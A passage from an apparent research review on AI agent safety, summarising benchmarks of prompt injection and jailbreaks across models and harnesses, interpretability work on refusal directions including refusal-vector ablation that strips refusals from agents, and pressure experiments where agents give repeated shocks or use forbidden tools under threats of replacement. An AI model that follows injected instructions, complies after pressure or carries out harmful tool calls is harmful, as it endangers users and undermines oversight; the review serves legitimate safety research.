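Many more studies keep the harness fixed and change only the model. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a real browser, file system, command line and messaging platform. Of the tasks where harm was possible, agents behaved unsafely in 49% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% with o3-mini. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues) tested seven models as assistants for food delivery, shopping and travel. Across 750 tasks, attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. In one case, the agent had the user's allergy details, but false product information led it to order food containing the allergen.

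More competent agents aren't necessarily safer. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on office tasks in OpenClaw. The five best completed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks, but their rates of unsafe action ranged from 7% to 23%, with no consistent relation between the two.

Even with a fixed harness, models don't face quite the same test, because a different first step leads to a different context later on. Bazinska and colleagues avoid this by freezing the agent at a vulnerable moment. They insert an attack into the context $C_t$ and ask each model only for its next output. A model's vulnerability score is

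$$V(m) = \frac{1}{30 \times 21}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\sum_{j=1}^{21} \bar{s}_{ij}(m),$$

where $\bar{s}_{ij}(m)$ rates from 0 to 1 how far attack $j$ achieved its aim in frozen situation $i$, averaged over five repetitions. There are 30 situations, with 21 attacks for each. The attacks are the strongest 210 of 194,331 that people wrote while playing an online game.

Bazinska and colleagues scored 34 models this way. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off, and only modestly safer when it was on. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. The ranking also changed with the kind of attack, so a model that resists hidden instructions well may be worse at keeping its own instructions secret. Because this method tests the model without the rest of the agent, it can't estimate how often a harness would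 let a poisoned document into the context.

Bazinska and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made most models more secure, except for the smallest. Zheng and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in four models and got mixed results. When an attacker had tampered with the agent's system instructions, reasoning made all four models more vulnerable, by up to 42 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra steps to justify instructions they already trusted. When the attacker had planted false memories, reasoning lowered attack success by 8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but raised it by up to 26 points for Qwen-Plus. Each comparison rests on about 50 tasks, so the 8-point drop amounts to about four tasks and is much easier to attribute to chance than the 42-point increase.

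### Whether attacks carry over to another model

Changing models would at least force attackers to start again if attacks worked only on the model they were written for. Two public competitions provide evidence on whether attacks are that specific. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the earlier one, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants eventually got agents on every model to show every kind of forbidden behaviour.

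Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the less robust ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. The organisers then tried some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, and both broke the rules on nearly all the behaviours within 100 attempts. Robustness had little to do with size or capability. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but wasn't correspondingly harder to attack.

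*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 13 models. Participants could use only prompt injection and had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low compared with benchmark results because they include failed drafts, while benchmarks often reuse attacks that have already worked.

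Some attack strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But the organisers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any of the closed commercial models. Switching models therefore blocks some existing attacks, though a developer can't know which without trying them.

### The same model in another harness

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, tested how prompt injection success varied with the model and with the harness. In OpenClaw, attack success rates for five models ranged from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for GPT-5.1. Sonnet's rate was higher in the two other harnesses tested, at 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. The 8.6-point rise in Nanobot amounts to about ten of the 120 test cases, so it's fairly weak evidence that OpenClaw is safer overall.

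The most effective kind of attack also changed with the harness. Sonnet was most vulnerable in OpenClaw to instructions hidden in skill files, which the agent treats as operating procedures, but in Nanobot it was most vulnerable to emails. A developer who had tested in OpenClaw and focused protection on skill files would need to reassess those protections after moving to Nanobot.

Differences are larger between OpenClaw and the harnesses that AI companies build for their own models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, gave agents legitimate tasks with limits on which tools and data they could use, and scored how well they kept to those limits, from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 in OpenClaw and 0.53 in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 in OpenClaw and 0.34 in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 therefore looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when both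 run in OpenClaw, but less safe when each runs in its maker's harness.

Both models completed more tasks in their makers' harnesses. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lower score to the larger number of actions it took in Codex, since every action is another chance to overstep. But these harnesses differ from OpenClaw in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature made the difference.

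Running a model with no harness is the extreme case of changing the harness. In *Mind the Gap* (a different paper from Cartagena and Teixeira's), Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues built a tool called AgentSeer that breaks an agent's run into individual actions and tests each one. In chat, jailbreaks succeeded on 50% of harmful goals with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39% with GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers copied prompts that had worked in chat into the agents, 28% still worked on Gemini and 57% on GPT-OSS. But when they revised attacks to suit the agent's situation, they achieved some goals that had failed in chat. Replaying known chat jailbreaks is therefore a poor safety test for an agent, because it can miss attacks that depend on the agent's context.

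*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared four GPT models with and without five harnesses designed for scientific research. The study used 50 harmful chemistry requests and scored only the written answers. Without a jailbreak, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests on its own, but to 20% in the ChemToolAgent harness, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. The other two harnesses made almost no difference. The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, was no worse in any of the five harnesses than on its own when the requests were direct.

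A harness can also make the choice of model matter less for safety. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes a layer of explicit rules outside the model that governs its tool calls. Its developers tested five models under these rules on AgentDojo, a common set of prompt-injection tests. No attack succeeded with any of the models, while the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack ranged from 23% to 61%, depending on the model. But a 0% attack success rate on a fixed set of tests can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers have broken other defences with the same score by adapting their attacks to them.

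### When the model changes

Developers sometimes train a model further to make it better at agent tasks, and this can weaken its refusals. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that safety-trained models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks, and less likely to refuse them, after training on agent tasks, even though nobody had trained them to be harmful. This is consistent with refusal being a learned tendency that later training can disturb. A company that trains a model on examples of successful wire transfers therefore can't assume that the original developer's safety results still hold.

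A newer version from the original developer isn't always safer either. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found lower attack success in newer versions of some model families, but the size of the improvement varied. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, GLM-5 caused harm less often than GLM-4.7, but DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm more often than DeepSeek-V3. The share of all runs that ended in harm rose from about 54% for V3 to 69% for V3.2, partly because V3.2 failed at far fewer tasks.

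Lee and colleagues' results show how misleading a bare model's score can be when a developer upgrades. They also used an adaptive attack, which rewrites a harmful request based on the model's or agent's response. The table combines their rates for the bare models with the changes they report for each harness.

| Adaptive attack success | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
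| Bare model | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

Going from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 cut the attack's success rate on the bare model from 56% to 2%. In four of the harnesses the same upgrade lowered it by only 8 to 20 points, and in CACTUS it rose by 24. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna look equally safe on their own, but GPT-6-Luna is much safer in every harness. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once, on 50 requests, so 2% is a single request and small differences mean little. A jump from 2% to 60% is too large to explain that way. The researchers don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the jump, and they recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, system instructions, tools or control software change.

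This advice assumes that the developer knows about the change. A model that runs on someone else's servers can change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function, written by Claude Sonnet 4, that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect a silent change in the infrastructure. The check was small and manual, and ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain a single failure. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to run the same tests repeatedly before any change and learn how much the results normally vary.

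An overall safety score can also stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests that two versions of a system handle differently:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action. Suppose a bank tests 1,000 fraudulent transfer requests. The old version wrongly approves 20 of them, and the new version refuses those but approves 20 others. Both have an error rate of 2%, but $D$ is 4%, and the bank now has 20 new failures to investigate. The measure doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, and it misses changes within a category, such as a transfer that both versions approve but the new one sends to the wrong account. The bank would need to compare the arguments of the tool calls as well.

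Replacing an agent's model may not remove the old model's habits if the agent keeps its memory. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that a model given its predecessor's session history reasoned more like the predecessor in shopping and travel tasks. The study measured performance rather than safety, but unsafe habits might carry over in the same way. When Zheng and colleagues planted records of unsafe behaviour in agents' memories, attacks succeeded more than half the time with every model except Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers should therefore test a new model with the memory it will inherit as well as with an empty one.

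The number of tests limits what a developer can conclude from a clean result. If the true rate of unsafe actions is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 50 independent tests is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. It takes around 300 tests to bring that chance down to 5%.

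## What measurements inside models show

Behavioural tests don't explain why a model that refuses a request in chat carries it out when it has tools. The model might be worse at recognising harm in a long prompt full of tool descriptions. Or it might recognise the harm almost as well but be less likely to refuse. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models because they can read and change the numbers that the model computes before it produces any output.

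### Directions, scores and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called *activations*. Researchers usually look at the last token before the reply, because the activations there lead directly to a refusal, an answer or a tool call.

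To find what corresponds to harm in these numbers, researchers run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests and average the activations in each group. The *harm direction* is the *difference of means*, scaled to length one:

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\left\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \right\rVert}.$$

A *refusal direction* can come from the same calculation on requests that the model refused and requests it complied with. Some researchers also use that name for a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. The *projection* of a new request's activations $x$ onto the direction gives a single score,

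$$s(x) = x^{\top} r,$$

which is higher when the activations look more like those of the harmful requests. Researchers report how well the score separates the two groups as an AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A score can separate harmful requests from harmless ones even if the model makes no use of that information. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations and see what the model does. *Ablation* removes the part that lies along the direction, and *steering* adds a fixed amount $c$ of it:

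$$x \mapsto x - (x^{\top} r)\,r, \qquad x \mapsto x + c\,r.$$

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. If $x_{\text{tool}}$ and $x_{\text{chat}}$ come from the same request with and without tools, then patching along $r$ gives

$$x_{\text{tool}} \mapsto x_{\text{tool}} + \left(x_{\text{chat}}^{\top} r - x_{\text{tool}}^{\top} r\right) r.$$

The model continues its run with tools, but with the score that the request had in chat.

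### Removing refusal from the model and the agent

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which studied chat models. Removing one direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, tested whether the same change would affect an agent. They made the ablation permanent by editing every weight matrix $W$ that writes into the model's activations:

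$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W.$$

Lermen and colleagues tested an 8B and a 70B model as agents before and after an edit that removed refusal. The agents had tools for email, files, web browsing and cryptocurrency, and were given 28 harmful tasks, such as bribing a senator. Before the edit, the 70B model refused seven tasks and the 8B model refused three. Afterwards neither refused any, and the number of tasks completed rose from 18 to 26 for both. On 24 harmless tasks, the edited models completed 19 each, two or three fewer than before. The harness was the same throughout, so the agents inherited the loss of refusal from the models. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the researchers found 771 models whose names indicated the same kind of edit. Agents built on those models would probably inherit the missing refusals too.

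The unmodified models already showed a large gap between chat and action. In chat, they had refused all 28 requests, including one that only asked them to find a shop that sold sex toys and accepted cryptocurrency. This comparison is less reliable than the ablation result, because the system prompt told the models that they were not bound by any rules, which may have provoked refusals in chat.

The ablation shows that an agent's refusals depend on something in the model, but it doesn't explain why those refusals are weaker when an unmodified model has tools.

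### Harm stays readable, but refusal starts later

Rodríguez and colleagues computed harm directions for the eight open-weight models whose refusals they had compared with and without tools. The direction derived from chat separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.811 to 0.947 in chat and 0.758 to 0.913 with tools, so most of the information about harm was still present with tools. In Qwen3-32B, the AUROC fell only from 0.944 in chat to 0.913 with tools, while the refusal rate fell from 97% to 30%.

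They repeated the comparison on privacy. The system prompt forbade disclosing other people's private information, and the user asked the model to send some. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat but only 0.4% when it had a messaging tool. But a direction in the model's activations, computed from the runs with tools, still separated the forbidden requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.977. This score may overstate how well the model recognises a privacy violation, because the harmless requests included an explicit instruction to put nothing private in the message, and the direction could have separated the two groups by that wording.

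Models can also represent a request as harmful in chat without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal inside models. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Rodríguez and colleagues next compared refusal rates for requests with the same harm score. In chat, the models refused most harmful requests whether their scores were high or low. With tools, refusals were rare below a certain score and common above it. Let $\tau$ be the score at which a model refuses half the time. Then the researchers found that

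$$\tau_{\text{tools}} > \tau_{\text{chat}}.$$

The difference was largest for the lowest-scoring third of harmful requests, which the models refused 43 to 98 percentage points less often when they had tools.

Suppose a bank's model gives a harm score of 4 to a vague request to move money before an audit and 9 to an openly stated theft. If its refusal threshold is 2 in chat and 6 with tools, it will refuse both requests in chat but only the theft when it can make the transfer. The vague request's harm score is 4 in both cases.

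The threshold describes how refusals vary with the score, and the researchers didn't find a part of the model that sets it. They also couldn't locate the chat threshold precisely, because in five models it was below the score of every harmful request. Some of the refusals in chat probably reflect a general reluctance that also made the models refuse many harmless tasks when they had no tools. This would make the chat threshold look lower than it is for harm alone.

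### Different neurons and more fragile refusals

The models also seem to compute harm somewhat differently in the two settings. In four of the later layers, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each *neuron*, a small unit inside a layer, contributed to the harm score. Within each setting, the contributions for one half of the requests closely matched those for the other half in seven of the eight models (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98). Between chat and tools, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45 across all eight.

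They then picked the neurons that contributed relatively more in chat and those that contributed relatively more with tools. They disabled each group by replacing its activity with its average for harmless requests. If both settings relied on the same neurons, disabling either group should have had about the same effect in both. In seven models, with groups of at least 800 neurons, disabling a setting's own group lowered that setting's score more than disabling the other group did. Disabling random neurons with similar overall contributions also had less effect than disabling the setting's own group.

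The exception was gpt-oss-20b, the only one of the eight models that sends each token through just some of its parts. The pattern also didn't hold consistently for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. More importantly, the test measured the harm score, not refusal. The result is therefore evidence that different neurons help represent harm in the two settings, but it doesn't show that this difference causes the missing refusals.

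Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. For each model, the researchers chose 8 to 12 requests that it refused both with tools and in chat, then ran an automated search for added text that would make it comply. With the same search budget in both settings, they broke 100% of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools and none in chat. For Ministral-3-8B, they broke 100% with tools and 92% in chat. The search was less effective on the two Gemma 4 models, breaking 20% and 25% of their refusals with tools and none in chat.

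A raised threshold could help explain this, since a request that scores just above the threshold needs only a small change to fall below it. But the search targeted a tool call in one setting and an agreeable opening phrase in the other, and one may be easier to reach than the other. The result for Llama 3.1 70B is convincing even with so few requests, but the smaller differences for Gemma amount to two or three requests each.

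### A weaker signal

Gupta and colleagues emphasise a fall in the signal itself. They computed a "refusal direction" from harmful and harmless chat requests and compared scores with and without tools. With tools, the average score on harmful requests fell in four of their five models and did not change significantly in Llama 3.1 70B. A low score predicted an unsafe call in all five, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.86, so the score could be useful for monitors that read activations.

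The format of the tool descriptions may be one cause of a weaker signal. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and scored the requests with a direction derived from chat. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.927 in chat, 0.891 after adding a role and instructions for using tools, and 0.740 after adding the tool descriptions. A chat prompt of similar length had an AUROC of 0.916, so length wasn't the main cause of the drop.

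Developers usually write tool descriptions in a notation of brackets and labelled fields. The AUROC recovered to 0.885 when Pan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions as plain text, but stayed low, at 0.776, when they kept the notation and replaced the meaningful words with nonsense. Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Format may also weaken refusal outside tool use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) is about models that have to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter.

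Pan and colleagues also tested whether the change in activations affected behaviour. They measured the average shift that the structured format caused on harmful requests, then subtracted it while the model was running. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and its harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. When they subtracted twice the shift, 77.5% of its outputs were unusable. They tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show how many legitimate calls the smaller correction would have stopped.

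### What happens when researchers restore the signal

If tools cause unsafe calls only by lowering the refusal score, restoring the score should prevent those calls. Gupta and colleagues tested this by setting each request's score in the run with tools to its score in chat. This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma.

The models hadn't refused all of these requests in chat, so complete success wouldn't have required reversing every unsafe call. The second column below estimates how many of the requests they had refused, based on the rates in the main experiment.

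| Model | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Reversed because the model made no call | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 24% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 20% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 58% | 34% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 13% | 9% | 96% |

Patching looks better by this standard than by the raw percentages in Mistral and Command R, where it reversed more than half as many unsafe calls as we might hope for. In Qwen, it fell far short of that number. Llama's 13% is unsurprising because its average score hadn't fallen with tools, so there was little to restore. The estimates are rough, especially for Llama, which made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts in this test but 29% in the main experiment.

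In Gemma, patching reversed more unsafe calls than the number of chat refusals would predict, almost always by stopping the call. This suggests that patching suppressed tool use more generally instead of restoring the model's chat refusals. There is also reason to doubt that this direction represents refusal in Gemma, because ablating it in chat raised refusals of harmful requests from 66% to 100%. Refusals also rose in Qwen, from 78% to 94%, but fell as expected in Command R, Mistral and Llama.

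Even a good refusal direction may capture only part of what produces a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that different kinds, such as refusals based on safety or on a lack of ability, had different directions. Gupta and colleagues also patched only one layer and one direction, so the missing part of the effect could lie elsewhere in the model.

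### Why steering also stops legitimate calls

Steering has a similar problem. It adds the same push to every request, harmful or not, and a strong enough push stops the model from calling tools. In Mistral, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also cut tool use on harmless requests from 51% to 5%. In Llama, tool use on harmless requests fell from 93% to 12%. Gentler steering worked better in Mistral, where it reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing harmless tool use, but most of the unsafe calls remained.

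*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why tool calls are so easy to switch on or off together. The researchers gave models pairs of coding requests that differed only in one verb, such as "write" in one and "discuss" in the other. The first verb led to a tool call and the second to a written answer. In Qwen3-8B, copying all the activations at one layer and token from the "write" run into the "discuss" run produced a tool call every time.

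The average difference in activations between the paired runs gave a *tool-call direction*. Adding this direction made the model call tools, and subtracting it stopped the calls, including those for web searches, database queries and email. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations, where subtracting the direction stopped 37% of calls. If steering towards refusal also moves activations against this direction, it will suppress legitimate transfers as well as fraudulent ones.

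Gong and colleagues also found that calling a tool was close to the default. With the full agent prompt, a neutral coding request had an 85% chance of starting a tool call. Removing the instructions for formatting a call reduced this to almost zero. Words like "discuss" mainly suppressed the tendency to call a tool, while words like "write" left it in place. Gong and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, but refusing one may also require overcoming this tendency.

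Refusing in words and withholding a tool call are also only partly connected. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) computed a refusal direction from written answers without tools, then steered seven models along it as they decided whether to fetch a web page for a harmful request. Compared with steering along a random direction, this reduced calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Three models showed essentially no effect, but the settings used for those models left little room to detect one.

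### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

The two accounts are harder to tell apart than they sound. Suppose a model refuses when its harm score exceeds $\tau$, and tools lower every score by $\delta$. Then it refuses with tools when

$$s_{\text{chat}} - \delta > \tau, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad s_{\text{chat}} > \tau + \delta.$$

A weaker signal with the same threshold produces the same refusals as an unchanged signal with a higher threshold. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers need measurements and interventions inside the model.

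Two studies found that a weaker harm signal doesn't fully explain why models refuse less when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with the same harm score, and the models still refused less with tools. When Gupta and colleagues restored the score to its level in chat, most unsafe calls remained in four of five models. Both results are consistent with a change in how the model turns a given score into an action. Gong and colleagues' findings suggest that the agent's prompt may cause this change by creating a tendency to call tools, which takes a stronger harm signal to overcome.

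The evidence is mixed on whether tools weaken the signal for harm in particular. In every model Rodríguez and colleagues tested except gpt-oss-20b, the harm score was lower with tools for 81% to 100% of requests. But the activations also shifted in many other directions, and the shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles when compared with shifts along 400 random directions in each model. The drop that Gupta and colleagues found may therefore be part of a general change in the activations. Pan and colleagues' steering experiment is better evidence of a specific effect, because reversing the shift caused by the format restored many refusals.

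Some of the disagreement also comes from using a direction derived from chat to measure harm in an agent. For Llama 3.1 8B, Rodríguez and colleagues found that the chat direction's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.809 when the model had tools, not far from the fall from 0.927 to 0.740 that Pan and colleagues found. But a direction computed from runs with tools reached 0.892 in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment and 0.834 in Pan and colleagues'. So part of the apparent loss is information about harm that the model now represents along another direction, and a monitor built from chat data would miss some of it.

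A raised threshold fits more of the evidence than a weaker signal alone, though a weaker signal probably contributes in some models. The exact height of the threshold is uncertain because the rest of the activations also differ between the two settings, so the same score may not represent the same perceived harm in both.

### What the measurements leave open

All of these measurements come from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. The most capable agents run on closed models, whose activations outside researchers can't inspect. Rodríguez and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Gong and colleagues all ran Qwen3 without step-by-step reasoning, so their results may not hold for agents that reason before acting.

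These experiments also don't show which stage of training creates the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues list initial training on text, instruction training, safety training and training on tool use as possible sources. Pan and colleagues suspect that training on tool use teaches models to associate structured tool descriptions with taking action, but they didn't test this.

Nawal and colleagues tested whether more refusal training in plain text could reduce harmful tool calls. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. The rate of harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, while all three still called the tool on at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use the tool properly.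 They trained each model only once, and the tool could only fetch a web page, so it is unclear whether the same training would stop a model from sending money.

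## Pressing an agent after it refuses

A person may get past a model's refusal just by asking again, without the automated search that Rodríguez and colleagues needed to find text that would break it. The harness usually leaves the conversation open after a refusal, so the caller can keep pressing and the model has to decide again whether to comply.

### Why one refusal is weak protection

If a bank's agent refuses a thief's request to transfer money, the thief can try again with another argument. The agent has to refuse every attempt, because a completed transfer may be irreversible.

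Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the agent gives way to 5% of such requests and that each request is independent of the others. The chance that it gives way at least once in $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is about 40% for ten requests and 64% for twenty.

Real turns aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier refusals before it answers the next request. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent gives way at request $i$ after refusing all the earlier ones. Then the chance that it gives way at some point is

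$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

An earlier refusal may make the agent more likely to refuse again, which lowers $p_i$, the chance that it gives way on the $i$th request. It may also show the caller which argument to try next, which raises $p_i$. Repeated asking may also make no difference. If the agent always gives way on 5% of stolen transfers and never on the rest, the total failure rate is still 5% after ten requests. A 5% failure rate on the first request is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate from 5% up over a whole conversation. To find out which of these patterns applies, researchers have to keep asking after the first refusal.

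### A Milgram experiment with language models

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Of 40 volunteers, 26 continued through all 30 shock levels. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes an early attempt to reproduce the experiment with a language model. Obedience fell most sharply at 300 volts, when the victim starts refusing to take part.

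*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) put 11 open models in the volunteer's role. Ordinary program code played the experimenter and the victim, using prepared lines. The model had 12 numbered shock buttons. It had to start each reply with a line saying whether it pressed the button or refused, and could then add a comment. When it refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in a trial. The count carried over between buttons, so if a model refused twice and then gave in, its next refusal drew the third, firmer demand. If the model still refused after the fifth demand, the trial ended.

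The researchers varied three features of the experiment:

- whether the harness kept the model's comments in the conversation history or only its decisions, as an agent's harness might do to save space;
- whether the fifth demand told the model that it had no choice or threatened to shut it down;
- whether the harness made every second button press itself and recorded it in the history as the model's own.

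This gave eight conditions. With 30 trials per model in each, there were 2,640 runs.

Most models reached or came close to the last button in at least some trials, but only a few commonly obeyed to the end. Gemma 3n and LFM2-24B pressed the last button in nearly every trial in almost all conditions, while MiniMax M2.5 pressed it in only one of its 240 trials and Kimi K2.5 never got past button 10. Across all models and conditions, about 30% of trials reached the last shock, compared with 65% of Milgram's volunteers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the models had fewer buttons and the experimenter's script was different.

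The most obedient models, Gemma 3n, LFM2-24B and gpt-oss-20b, faced about three demands or fewer on average, and in some trials they reached the final shock without any. The gradual increase in the shocks therefore explains much of their obedience better than insistence after a refusal does. In some conditions, however, there was at least one trial in which gpt-oss-20b refused at or near the first button and later pressed the last one.

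The threat of shutdown made the least difference of the three changes. MiniMax M2.5 even stopped sooner when the experimenter used it.

### What the model sees of its own objections

Removing the model's comments from the history made the most difference. With the comments, an average of 7.50 out of 30 trials reached the last shock, or about 330 of 1,320 in total. Without them, the average was 10.68, or about 470 of 1,320.

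Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran no significance tests. Chance variation between runs would not easily explain a difference of 140 trials, but the difference may not apply to models in general. With only 11 models, a few can strongly affect the average, and removing comments had the largest effect on how far DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small went.

Suppose a bank's agent makes a transfer but comments that the caller's story doesn't make sense. If the harness later shortens the history to a list of completed actions, the comment is lost and the transfer looks like a routine approval. The comment might have led the agent to refuse the next transfer request. However, keeping comments slightly increased the share of garbled replies in the experiment.

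The button presses that the harness inserted also made models more likely to reach the last shock, and delayed their first refusal from button 7.50 to button 9.05 on average. Pihlakas and Dagohoy argue that the insertions could account for only one button of this delay, because they covered only every second button, and that the rest reflects a change in the models' behaviour. This doesn't follow if refusal is partly random. With no limit on the number of buttons, a model with a 20% chance of refusing at each one would first refuse at button 5 on average. If it could answer only at every second button, that average would rise to button 10 without any change in its behaviour. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a record of past compliance makes models more compliant.

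### Refusals that the harness discards

Some refusals may not have counted, because the harness discarded any reply that didn't follow the required format and prompted the model again. A model could therefore refuse in plain words and then press the button on the next try.

Badly formatted replies mattered most for OpenAI's two open models. For every correctly formatted refusal, gpt-oss-20b produced between 4.4 and 8.4 badly formatted replies, depending on the condition, and gpt-oss-120b produced between 1.8 and 7.6. Most other models produced fewer than one for every two correctly formatted refusals, and Kimi K2.5 produced almost none. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of the badly formatted replies were refusals, but they haven't validated this.

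If they are right, retrying can greatly increase compliance without any change in the model. Let $c$ be the chance that a reply complies, and $b$ the share of refusals with a bad format. Suppose that compliant replies are always well formatted and that the harness retries until it gets a usable answer. Then the chance that the usable answer is compliant is

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{c}{c + (1 - c)(1 - b)}.$$

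If a hypothetical model refused 90% of the time but formatted 80% of its refusals incorrectly, compliance would make up $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20)$, or about 36%, of the decisions the harness recorded. The 80% share is realistic for gpt-oss-20b if all its badly formatted replies were refusals, because the ratios above would then put that share at 81% to 89%.

The experiment limited this effect by ending a trial after too many badly formatted replies in a row and counting the trial as a refusal. The results for the two gpt-oss models are still hard to interpret, because they depend on both what the models decided and whether the harness could parse their replies. Pihlakas and Dagohoy recommend training models to keep to the format when they refuse. Developers could also change the harness so that it doesn't ask again after an unreadable reply. Like the other limits outside the model,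 this fix wouldn't rely on the model's judgement.

### Pressure when the safe tool fails

At work, pressure often comes from a task that is going badly. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, with a message explaining that the fault was in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's call. The agent could therefore finish the task only by using the forbidden tool.

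If the agent didn't use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the agent. The first messages came from automated systems and the last from executives or board members. The agent had up to 12 turns after each message, and if it gave up on the task, it received the next message. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources), each with all six kinds of pressure. All the tools were simulated.

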